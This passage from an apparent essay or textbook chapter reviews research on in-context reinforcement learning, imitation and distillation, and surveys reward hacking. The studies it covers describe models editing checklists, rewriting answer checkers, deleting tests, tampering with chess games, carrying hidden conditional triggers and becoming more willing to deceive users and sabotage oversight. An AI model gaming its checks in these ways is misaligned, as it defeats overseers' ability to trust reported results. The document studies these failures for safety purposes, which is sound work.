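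These models also learn from more than imitation. The two main studies used models that developers had tuned after pretraining to follow instructions or to reason. For example, developers trained Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 mini with reinforcement learning, and Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 with direct preference optimization. The latter trains a model to favor the better of two answers and has the same optimum as maximizing reward with a KL penalty. If such a model improves in context, the ability may come from this later training.

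### The claim that reward is enough

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward Is Enough* that language models can already do reinforcement learning in context, given the right prompt. The model answers a question and receives a numerical score, with no explanation of what was wrong. The next prompt repeats the question and includes the model's earlier answers and their scores, with each score labeled "Reward". In one version, the instructions alternate between asking for an answer unlike any earlier one and asking for one that will score higher.

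They tested this on the Game of 24, a relative of Countdown in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions, and the same model, with a different prompt, scored each step by whether 24 could still be reached. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, one attempt was 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10, and the steps scored 3, 3 and 0. The scores show that the mistake was in the last step, where 6 × 4 would have made 24.

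The method with alternating instructions solved 90 of 100 problems at least once within 50 attempts. Independent sampling solved 49, and a method in which the model criticizes its own answers in words solved 47. Rewards also helped in creative writing, contest mathematics and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, though the advantage over verbal criticism was often small. The chapter on the method in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it "(apparent)" reinforcement learning and advises using a separate model to give the rewards, so that the agent doesn't benefit from information available to the scorer.

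Song and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the reward matters. Performance fell when they set every reward to zero and, separately, when they kept only the last three attempts in the context. Asking for a different answer each time, with no rewards, also did much worse than the full method. This last comparison changes the instructions as well as the rewards, so it can't isolate the rewards' effect.

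Second, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts. The reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent samples reached 0.44, while the reward method kept improving over 200 attempts and reached 0.59. This is their most persuasive result because the model could not have remembered the abstracts. But the measure doesn't penalize extra words, so the model may have raised its score partly by writing longer abstracts. A run with scrambled scores would show whether it needed the real rewards to do this.

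Third, they examined attention inside Qwen3-32B, using prompts that contained five earlier attempts, each randomly labeled with a reward of 1 or 10. Of 2,048 attention heads (the units that determine which parts of the context the model draws on), 597 paid significantly more or less attention to an attempt depending on its label, where chance would give about 102. The labels clearly affect the model's internal processing, but this test does not show whether they improve its next answer.

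### Flipping the rewards

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, a different team from the Kwon group that worked on safe algorithm distillation, ran the missing control. They kept the prompt format the same and changed the rewards in four ways:

- The model saw the true rewards.
- The model saw flipped rewards, so that the best attempt appeared to be the worst.
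- The model saw random rewards.
- The model saw its earlier attempts with no rewards at all.

The tasks came from ScienceWorld and two sets of Python problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. Qwen-3.5-9B made 50 attempts at each programming problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, with 40 tasks from each set.

The model did clearly better with earlier attempts and their true rewards in its context than with no earlier attempts. It did about as well when the rewards were random or missing. With flipped rewards, it still did much better than with no earlier attempts, though slightly worse than with true rewards on the programming tasks. If the model had been maximizing the reward it saw, flipping the rewards should have made it worse with practice.

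This is strong evidence that most of the improvement did not depend on the rewards, but the rewards may still have had a moderate effect. On HumanEval+, true rewards raised the final score by 0.037 compared with no rewards, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.130. The upper end of that interval, an extra 13% of tests passed, would be a useful gain.

When attempts accumulate in the context, changing the rewards also changes which attempts the model sees. To avoid this, Kwon and colleagues gave six models the same five attempts under every reward condition, on 30 problems from each programming set, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, the attempts didn't improve on the baseline even with true rewards. In 133, true rewards beat the baseline but did no better than random or flipped ones. Only 14 pairs were reward-sensitive, meaning that true rewards did better than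 both random and flipped ones.

The count of 14 is less informative than it looks. If rewards made no difference and scores never tied, true rewards would still score highest in at least a third of the 147 improving pairs, or about 49. The count is probably lower because of ties, which Kwon and colleagues class as improvement regardless of reward. If a model solves a problem every time after seeing some attempts, that problem can't be used to detect an effect of reward. The more capable models benefited more often from seeing attempts (GPT-5 mini on 39 of 60 problems, Llama 3.1 8B on 10), but no model had more than two reward-sensitive problems in either set.

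### Repeating what is in the context

What the models mostly did was repeat themselves. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts in the context and measured how much the presence of one attempt $\tau$ raised the model's probability of writing it again:

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau \mid q, \mathcal{M}) - \log \pi(\tau \mid q, \mathcal{M} \setminus \{\tau\}),$$

averaged over the attempt's tokens, where $q$ is the problem and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of ten attempts. With no rewards shown, $\Delta$ was 0.416 for the worst attempt, so its presence made each of its tokens about 1.5 times as probable. Adding true rewards lowered this to 0.360, and labeling the worst attempt as the best raised it to 0.474.

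These shifts go in the direction expected from reinforcement learning. Kwon and colleagues put the reward effect at 14% of the effect of showing the attempt, because neither label moved $\Delta$ by more than 0.058 from its value without rewards. But the difference between a low label and a high one is 0.114, or 27% of the effect of showing the attempt, which is not negligible.

They also sampled 500 programs per condition and counted how often the model reproduced a given attempt, ignoring superficial differences in the code.

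| What the context contained | Repeated the worst attempt | Repeated the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's reward flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| The same, with true rewards and this attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

Without rewards, the model repeated its worst attempt more often than its best. True rewards reversed that order, so the model does use them. But labeling all ten attempts as failures only reduced the share of programs that repeated one of them from 30.5% to about 27%, and an instruction to try a different direction left it at about 30%. With no attempts in the context, the model still wrote one of those ten programs 16.3% of the time.

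Moving the best attempt to the end had by far the largest effect, while moving the worst attempt there had almost no effect. Both attempts kept their true rewards. Kwon and colleagues conclude from the first result that position matters far more than reward, but the model may copy the most recent attempt mainly when its reward is high. Placing the best attempt last with a flipped reward would test this, but the paper doesn't report that condition.

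The model did about as well with damaged attempts in its context as with intact ones. On MBPP+, it averaged 0.245 with its own earlier attempts, 0.243 when the researchers shuffled the middle lines of each program, and 0.242 when they inserted a random token that broke the code. With programs written for other problems, it averaged 0.122. The model seems to take useful pieces from an attempt at the right problem even when the whole program doesn't make sense, which is closer to recognizing a task than to learning from the outcome.

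The ScienceWorld results are harder to interpret. Shuffling the actions did no harm there either, but replacing the real history with attempts at other tasks also barely changed the score (−43.0, against −42.2 with the real history, where a serious mistake loses 100 points). The real history may therefore not have helped much, in which case shuffling it would make little difference.

Two further results suggest that how the reward is presented is part of the problem. When Kwon and colleagues replaced the numbers in ScienceWorld with words such as "failure" and "partial success", flipping the words did hurt performance. A context filled with the highest-scoring attempts also worked better than one filled with the lowest-scoring. In that case, ordinary software compares the rewards, and the model only has to copy the attempts it is shown. A developer can thus build a system that improves with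 reward even if the model itself makes little use of it.

Kwon and colleagues tested open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial ones, with raw attempts and rewards in the context. They didn't test models above 100 billion parameters, and they mostly left out systems that summarize their experience as lessons. Song and colleagues mostly used larger models, and their Game of 24 rewards identified the step that went wrong, which is more useful than one score for a whole program. Both studies could be right about their own settings. Kwon and colleagues do show, however, that a rising score over repeated attempts doesn't prove that reward is driving the improvement.

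The same caution applies to *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents received the record of their own earlier attempts at 749 software tasks and their success rate rose from 5.3% to 76.4%. The record could include a successful attempt, so an agent could do well by simply repeating it. Gou and colleagues then trained a model without the record to imitate what the same model does with it. The trained model solved 51.4% of the tasks, while a model trained directly on the recorded attempts solved 8.0%. As in algorithm distillation, imitating a process that had learned from experience worked much better than imitating the individual actions.

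Copying has a drawback when the task changes slightly. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports that retained experience helps agents avoid repeating exploration but can lead them to skip checks that the current task needs.

### When only the reward is informative

A program carries information about its problem regardless of its score, but a lever's name doesn't indicate how often it gives a reward, so a model that learns to choose the better lever must be using the rewards. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparable test with text classification, in which the model guessed a label and learned only whether the guess earned a reward. Models with 500 million to 70 billion parameters improved, even when the labels were meaningless symbols. But they had trouble reasoning about their errors, and learning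 was unstable until the researchers adjusted the method.

So language models can learn from reward in context, but when they choose between levers, their weakness is almost the opposite of the one in the programming tests. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that models give too much probability to an action once it has earned a reward, and may keep choosing it when a better one is available. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the meaning of the options' names also biases how models explore, and that the 8-billion-parameter models it tested explored too little.

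In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) compared an ordinary language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with the learning algorithm UCB. They described the levers as videos or items of clothing to recommend. UCB had picked the best option 32.7% of the time after 100 choices and 65.0% after 1,000. Gemini, given a summary of its results so far, improved only from 9.3% to 10.7%.

They then applied algorithm distillation by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on UCB's histories, written out as text. They compared models and algorithms across 16 versions of the task by win rate, which is how often one earned significantly more than another. Fine-tuning raised Flash's win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%, above the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro but well below UCB's 90.6%. A model fine-tuned on easy tasks with 5 options also improved on hard ones with 20.

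### A copy greedier than its source

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) compares several ways of teaching the same skill to Qwen 2.5 models. One model was trained with log loss on text that calculates UCB's score for each lever. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its choice matched UCB's and 0 otherwise. A third received the levers' own payouts as its reward. Each training run had 50 pulls, and each test had 300. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models on five-lever machines.

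| Player | Average reward | Pulls of the best lever | Runs without the best lever from pull 50 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB (the source) | 1.04 | 81% | 2 of 64 |
| Model before this training | 0.79 | 63% | 0 of 64 |
| Trained on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 4 of 64 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 5 of 64 |
| Rewarded with payouts | 1.01 | 80% | 1 of 64 |

Both imitators matched UCB on average, but they seem to have abandoned the best lever more often than UCB did. The counts are too small to be sure.

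The model rewarded for matching UCB explained its choices in writing, and its explanations suggest a cause. Early in training it wrote the correct formula but made mistakes in the arithmetic. By the end, it nearly always gave a lever $a$ that it had pulled $n_a$ times the bonus

$$c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n_a+1)}{n_a}},$$

where UCB has $\ln t$, with $t$ the total number of pulls. With $c = 0.5$, a lever pulled twice has a UCB bonus of 0.70 after 50 pulls and 0.84 after 300, so UCB eventually tries it again. In the model's version the bonus stays at 0.37 until the next pull of that lever, which may never come.

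Chen and colleagues explain that UCB mostly picks the lever with the highest average later in a run, so a model can match most of its choices without learning the full rule. This resembles Krueger's worry that a copy could lose a planner's limits if they rarely affect the recorded behavior, though here the copy lost a safeguard against giving up on a lever too soon. The model trained on written calculations followed UCB's choices more closely, but its arithmetic errors jumped at the 51st pull, the first beyond the length of its training runs. A similar model trained only on payouts of 0 and 1 miscalculated when rewards were negative, then often ignored its own results.

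## Does an imitator inherit its source's extremes?

UCB is a moderate source as long as the payouts it receives reflect what the designers want. If one lever's payouts are misleading, UCB will still pursue them, and so will an accurate copy of UCB, even if none of the payouts in its training data were misleading. This complicates the claim that a moderate imitator needs a moderate source, because an imitator can inherit extreme behavior either by copying extreme actions in its training data or by copying a learning rule that produces them when payouts are misleading.

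A model that imitates a fully trained expert inherits the expert's fixed behavior. Suppose a coding agent learned to get full marks by deleting the tests. A model trained on its finished work will delete tests too, and will probably keep doing so after developers change the scoring so that deletion earns nothing. A model that imitates how an agent learns inherits a way of responding to reward. It would stop deleting tests once deletion earned no reward, but it might also discover a loophole that its source never encountered. Developers who search the training data for bad behavior would find the deleted tests in the expert's record, but they might find no bad behavior in a learner's record.

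### A lever that misreports its value

Suppose a machine has 10 levers and allows 100 pulls, the size that Laskin and colleagues used. Nine ordinary levers give a reward of 0.5 every time. The tenth is flawed: it shows a reward of 1, but each pull does unrecorded harm that makes its actual value −1. UCB pulls every lever once and then follows its usual formula with $c = 0.5$. Because the rewards never vary, one can work out its choices exactly. It starts a second round of the ordinary levers after 16 pulls and a third after 45. The other 73 pulls go to the flawed lever. An exact copy makes the same choice as UCB for every possible record, so it also pulls the flawed lever 73 times.

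A moderate expert, by contrast, knows which levers are safe and always pulls the same one on a given machine. If it pulled the same lever on every training machine, and that lever is still safe on a new machine, its copy never pulls the flawed one. If the expert's lever differed from machine to machine, the copy can't infer the right lever for a new machine. It picks its first lever at random and then repeats that choice, because the expert never switched.

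| Player | Pulls of the flawed lever | Total reward displayed | Total actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 73 | 86.5 | −59.5 |
| Exact copy of UCB | 73 | 86.5 | −59.5 |
| Copy of an expert with one lever for all machines | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Copy of an expert whose lever varied | 10 on average | 55 on average | 35 on average |

The copy of UCB has the highest displayed reward but by far the lowest actual reward. In nine runs out of ten the copy never pulls the flawed lever, and in the tenth it pulls only that lever, which produces the average of 10 in the last row.

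The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. With $c = 1$, UCB explores more and pulls the flawed lever only 37 times. A trained copy also never matches its source exactly. But Laskin's copy played nearly as well as UCB when the researchers reversed the usual pattern of rewards, so it seems able to follow an unusual reward.

Now suppose that an expert trained on machines where lever 7 had the flaw always pulls lever 7, and its copy does the same in all 100 pulls. If developers repair the machine so that lever 7 displays 0, the copy will probably keep pulling it, because its training data contained no examples of switching. UCB and its exact copy would pull the repaired lever only twice in 100 pulls. Changing the reward is therefore more likely to correct a copy of a learner than a copy of an expert, but also more likely to mislead it.

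### False rewards in context

Experiments with false rewards have come close to this example. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) tested the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which imitates the best action rather than a learner's next one. The model played machines with five levers for 500 pulls. On a random 40% of pulls, an attacker shifted the reward shown to the model by a fixed amount for each lever. Adding 2 to a poor lever's reward on those pulls raises its apparent average by 0.8. The true averages lie between 0 and 1, so this is enough to make most poor levers look like the best.

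The researchers trained a separate attacker against each player. They measured regret, which is how much less true reward a player earns than it would by always pulling the best lever. Pulling levers at random would give a regret of about 167.

| Player | Regret with honest rewards | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
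| The transformer after training against attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 |

The ordinary transformer was trained without false rewards, and they misled it badly, though less than they misled UCB. One plausible reason is that it had learned the normal range of payouts, so an implausibly high one influenced it less. UCB doesn't use such information, and a faithful copy of UCB wouldn't either.

Training against attackers helped a great deal, but it required someone to supply the truly best lever for every machine. Designers with a flawed reward often don't know the right answer. The extra training also gave no advantage when the shifts were random instead of chosen by a trained attacker (a regret of 38.7, against 37.2 for the ordinary transformer).

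Language models can also use feedback in their context to find loopholes. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave four OpenAI models tasks that reward specification gaming, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In one task, a model could earn a high reward only by editing a checklist so that it seemed to have finished research it had not done. After a poor attempt, the model saw its reward, wrote a reflection on how to do better, and tried again with all of this in its context.

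GPT-4o mini never edited the checklist in 10,000 independent single attempts, but it did so in 2% of 512 runs with feedback and reflection. GPT-4o edited it in 0.2% of single attempts. With feedback, the highest rate among the four models was 97%. A run counts as gaming if any of its attempts succeeds, which raises the rates with feedback relative to those for single attempts, but extra attempts alone can't explain the result for GPT-4o mini.

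The tasks offered no honest way to earn a high reward, so they don't show that a model would prefer cheating to doing the work. McKee-Reid and colleagues also did not try false or scrambled rewards. Language models often improve over repeated attempts without making much use of the reward, so the request to reflect may explain much of the result.

They then trained these discoveries into GPT-4o mini by fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts at a series of such tasks, and tested it with a single attempt and no feedback. When the training examples came from runs with feedback, the model overwrote its own reward function in a few cases, across two of three repetitions. It never did so when the examples came from single attempts. However, two of the three single-attempt repetitions stopped early, so the model had trained on fewer kinds of gaming.

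### Students of teachers that cheat

Much of the evidence on reward hacking, also called specification gaming, concerns student models that imitate finished solutions. In one test, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a Countdown puzzle in one Python file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model can solve the puzzle or rewrite the checking program so that any answer passes.

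The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated unprompted when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept the roughly 15,600 solutions that passed the check, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating. Khalifa and colleagues contrast this with *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), in which Taylor and colleagues deliberately used hacks for most of their demonstrations.

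After imitation alone, the students hardly ever cheated, as distribution matching predicts for a teacher that rarely cheats. The researchers then trained the students with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for passing the check. Several learned to cheat within 100 training steps, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems.

Two controls link this cheating to the teacher's hacks. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning without imitating a teacher first, only two learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B was not one of them. When the researchers removed the hacks before imitation and repeated the rest of the training, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

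A tiny share of hacks can matter this much because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. A model that cheats in 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of cheating at least once in 100 attempts. For a model that cheats once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.01%. Log loss keeps rare behavior in the copy, so an imitator that looks moderate can become extreme after one more training stage.

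A larger share of hacks in the training data had a larger effect. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. At 5%, two of the models leveled off at cheating rates of about 19% and 40%, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher percentages. The third reached about 80% at every percentage but took longer at 5%. Model family also mattered, as Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all after imitating the original data and then training for reward.

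The habit spread to ordinary programming problems, where models copied the expected answers from the visible tests into their code instead of rewriting the checking program. Among solutions by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B that passed those tests, the share that a monitoring model classified as hacks rose from 4% to 41% by the end of reinforcement learning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a comparable spread in o3-mini. A version that learned to hack through reinforcement learning also became more likely to deceive users about its tools and to sabotage oversight, while a baseline version became less likely to do either. Both results involve training for reward, so they don't show how far imitation alone would have spread the behavior.

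### What the context explains

Imitation alone can train a model to hack tests if all its training data are hacks. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on simple Python problems whose solutions all returned a fixed value to pass the one visible test. The model wrote the same kind of hack on new problems. They trained the comparison model only on correct solutions.

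They then added an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When they removed the instruction for testing, the student hacked less than one trained without it. With two of the four instructions, it also solved more new problems correctly than it had before any training, although it had never been shown a correct solution. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well, so the benefit did not come merely from changing the prompt between training and testing.

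A possible explanation is that log loss rewards the student for learning to hack on request when every training context asks for a hack. Without the request, the student has to learn to hack by default. This explanation seems incomplete, because none of the instructions made the original model hack before training, which suggests that it did not yet follow them. Still, two students can imitate the same extreme behavior and later show different amounts of it.

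### When the record looks harmless

Removing the hacks worked well for Khalifa and colleagues, but it doesn't always work. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from a teacher's output on an unrelated subject. The teacher, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, played chess against an engine in a setting where it could win only by tampering with the game. The researchers searched for a vector that made the model cheat when added to its internal activity. With this vector, the teacher tried to hack in nearly every game and won 90.6% of them.

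They then had the teacher continue 100,000 lists of numbers. Students that started from the same model learned to match the teacher's probabilities for the next piece of each list. The data contained only numbers and separators, with no chess or cheating. The table gives averages, with 64 games for each model tested.

| Model | Games in which it tried to hack |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.9% |
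| Students of the cheating teacher (three runs) | 58.3% |
| Students of an unaltered teacher or of teachers altered at random | at most 7.3% |

The controls rule out the possibility that training on numbers makes models cheat in general. Training on a record from an extreme source made the students much more extreme, although the record itself was as moderate as a record can be. This is some of the strongest evidence available that imitators can become extreme without an extreme record.

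Conditional behavior can transfer in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on this teacher's number lists answered in French on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others, so a developer who tested them without such names would miss this behavior.

A source's reasoning can also carry a tendency that its final answers don't show. In the forum post *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the researchers told GPT-4o mini to pass coding tests even if that meant writing special cases for incorrect ones, and it hacked 28% of the time. They kept only honest solutions, 146 in all, and checked many by hand. Then they removed the instruction from the prompts and trained the same model on these solutions and the reasoning that preceded them. Its hacking rate on new problems from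 the same set went up. When they left the instruction in during training, the rate went down.

Although the solutions were honest, half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an aim of passing them. The same data also made GPT-4o hack more, but reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had hacked a lot to begin with. The data may have taught a moderate tendency to hack, which was an increase for some models and a decrease for others. Several commenters proposed training on the answers without the reasoning to see whether the reasoning is responsible, but the post does not include that experiment.

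### Copies that fall short

Other students were milder than their teachers because they copied them poorly. None of the students in *Beyond Owls* fully matched its teacher, and the clearest failure came from a task unrelated to cheating. Dubiński and colleagues generated a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher to predict its outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. Its students learned only from its word lists and its answers to everyday requests, from which the researchers had removed all digits.

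A student that matched the teacher's probabilities explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the same texts without the probabilities explained none of it. This second student did learn the format of an answer, since it always gave four whole numbers, which the original model had done only 0.1% of the time.

Subliminal learning also seems to need a student and teacher that began as the same model. In a letter-counting task, a student from the teacher's family improved from 27.3% to 59.8% correct, while the teacher scored 95.2%. A student from a different family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as before training. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

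These failures limit how often an extreme source produces an extreme copy, but they are a poor basis for safety. Developers usually want a good copy, and the methods that helped these students copy a skill, such as matching the teacher's full probabilities, also transferred unwanted behavior more strongly. Careful filtering is more promising because in *Countdown-Code* it removed the cheating and kept the skill.

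### The missing experiment

All these student models imitated solutions, answers or lists of numbers. No published study seems to have distilled learning histories in which the reward was flawed, or to have taken a model distilled from histories with a sound reward and given it a flawed reward of a new kind. The dark rooms would be a good place to try both experiments.

In Dark Key-to-Door, the key and the door each give a reward of 1, once per episode. Suppose that in some rooms a fault makes the key's square give a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on it. An agent that stands there for 40 of its 50 steps gets 40, while one that opens the door, as the designers intended, gets little more than 2. An untrained agent would soon discover the fault, because standing still is one of its five possible actions, and the source algorithm should eventually learn to stand on the key.

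Researchers would train four kinds of copy:

- copies of learners in rooms without the fault;
- copies of learners in rooms where the fault is common;
- copies of finished experts from rooms without the fault;
- copies of finished experts from rooms where the fault is common.

The researchers would test every copy in new rooms of both types, record how often it opens the door, and run the source algorithm in the same rooms for comparison. Some tests would use scrambled rewards to check that the copies respond to the reward at all. In others, the researchers would repair the fault halfway through.

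The copies of learners from faultless rooms matter most. If they have learned the source's general rule, they should learn to stand on the key in faulty rooms, even though no history they imitated contains anything like it. If they have instead learned the kind of shortcut Marks described, they should remember two squares and walk on to the door. Once a faulty room is repaired, a copy of a learner should go back to opening the door, while a copy of an expert from faulty rooms may stay on a square that no longer gives a reward.

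The puzzles in *Countdown-Code* would suit a larger version, because software can check exactly whether a solution is honest. Length is the obstacle, since each attempt is a whole written solution and a history long enough to show a language model discovering a hack through reinforcement learning could contain many thousands of attempts.

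## Does a moderate source guarantee a moderate imitator?

Even if developers remove every extreme act from the training data, the imitator will only approximate the moderate source that remains. Whether it is moderate too depends on the errors that remain after training and on what developers do with it afterward.

### How much a small divergence allows

If the KL divergence between source and imitator is 0.02 nats over an episode, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any event's probability to at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$. This bound doesn't rule out an imitator that takes an action in one episode out of ten when the source takes it in one out of a million.

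The true limit for such a rare act is lower. Pinsker's inequality covers all events at once, and it is nearly exact only for common ones. For example, an event with a probability of 50% under the source can reach 59.9% under the imitator. If the source takes an act with probability $p$ and the imitator with probability $s$, the divergence from source to imitator is at least

$$p \log \frac{p}{s} + (1-p) \log \frac{1-p}{1-s}.$$

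If the source's rate $p$ is one in a million, the divergence stays below 0.02 until the imitator's rate $s$ reaches about 2%. If the reversed divergence is 0.02, $s$ can be at most about 0.3%, which is still nearly 3,000 times the source's rate.

A limit on the ratio of the imitator's probability to the source's would protect directly against rare acts. If the imitator took no act more than ten times as often as the source, it would take a one-in-a-million act at most once in 100,000 episodes. Log loss sets no such limit, because giving a rare act far too much probability barely raises the loss.

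Quantilizers are agents with a built-in limit on the ratio. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $f$. Each action $a$ then has a probability of at most

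$$Q(a) \le \frac{B(a)}{f},$$

where $B(a)$ is its probability under the base distribution. With $f = 0.1$, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected cost of relying on the quantilizer is at most ten times that of relying on the base distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer can diverge from its base distribution by 2.3 nats, over 100 times the 0.02 in the example above. Even then, it takes the one-in-a-million act at most once in 100,000 episodes. An agent free to diverge by 2.3 nats in any way could take that act about 20% of the time.

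The protection weakens when the agent makes many choices, because each one can multiply the limit on a harm's probability by ten. If a harm requires six particular choices in a row, the limit is a million times the base rate. MIRI also notes that quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution and do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes this last condition precise. It divides the designers' true reward into a stated part, which the agent receives, and a hidden part. The quantilizer's guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden part, because otherwise large hidden benefits in the demonstrations can cancel out large hidden harms in the average. Suppose people choose an action with a hidden value of 1,000 half the time and one with a hidden value of −1,000 the other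 half, so the average hidden value is zero. If the harmful action has a slightly higher stated reward, a 0.5-quantilizer always picks it.

Carey also tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, such as a hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximize these rewards exploited the flaws in all three tasks and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations. These networks only approximated true quantilizers, so the limit on the ratio did not strictly apply to them.

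### How errors add up over long episodes

A small mistake can take an imitator into a situation that its training data does not cover, where it is likely to make more mistakes. The classical bound on this effect assumes the worst. Suppose each of $H$ steps is worth up to 1 in reward, the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a mistake forfeits the reward for that step and every later one. The expected loss is then at most

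$$\varepsilon\,\big(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon H^2}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, such an imitator loses about 5% of the reward in an episode of 100 steps and 37% in an episode of 1,000. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the imitator would lose 0.1% in both.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that training with log loss can avoid this growth. They assume that the source is deterministic, so it always does the same thing in the same situation, and that one of the $N$ policies the imitator could learn matches it exactly. After training on $n$ recorded episodes, the expected loss in reward is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

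$$\frac{8R \log(2N/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the most reward an episode can give. The length of the episode does not appear. If every step can add 1 to the reward, then $R = H$ and the loss grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

The classical bound assumes a given error rate per step. But log loss adds up over the whole record, so a longer episode gives training more chances to rule out a wrong policy. The source and the imitator also follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the source's path or the imitator's. Training on the source's episodes therefore also limits the chance of disagreement in the imitator's. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the share of reward lost did not increase with episode length.

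Developers may not be able to meet the conditions for this result. The number of possible policies must not grow with the length of the episode, which is reasonable for a network that uses the same weights at every step. If the source is random, the number of records needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount again grows with the square of the length in the worst case, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. The imitator may also be unable to match the source exactly, and a network that imitates people surely can't. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that log-loss training then gives worse results as episodes get longer.

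Even when all the conditions hold, the bound gives little protection against rare acts. Suppose the reward is 1 for an episode without some forbidden act and 0 for an episode with it. The bound then limits how much more often the imitator takes the act than the source does. If specifying a policy takes a million bits, developers need about 550 million recorded episodes to guarantee that this difference is below 1%, and about 5.5 trillion to guarantee that it is below one in a million. Real networks probably do much better than the bound, but this isn't guaranteed.

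### A reward maximizer tied to an imitator

When developers train an imitator further for reward, a KL penalty keeps the final model close to the imitator. Cohen and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee that the final model will be close to the people being imitated, even if the imitator is.

Suppose the people never disable a certain alarm, and the imitator disables it 1% of the time. The divergence from the people to the imitator is only 0.01 nats. If a final model also disables the alarm 1% of the time, the divergence from the final model to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the final model to the people is infinite, because it does something they never do.

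Reward training can make such an act much more common. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) compare the imitator to a prior belief and the reward to evidence. The evidence reweights each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator takes some act once in a million times, and the act earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0.

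| Strength of the penalty ($\beta$) | Probability of the act after reward training |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 3 in a million |
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

If the imitator had given the act a probability of exactly zero, that probability would have stayed at zero for every $\beta$. The difference between zero and one in a million has almost no effect on log loss, but it can determine what the final model does.

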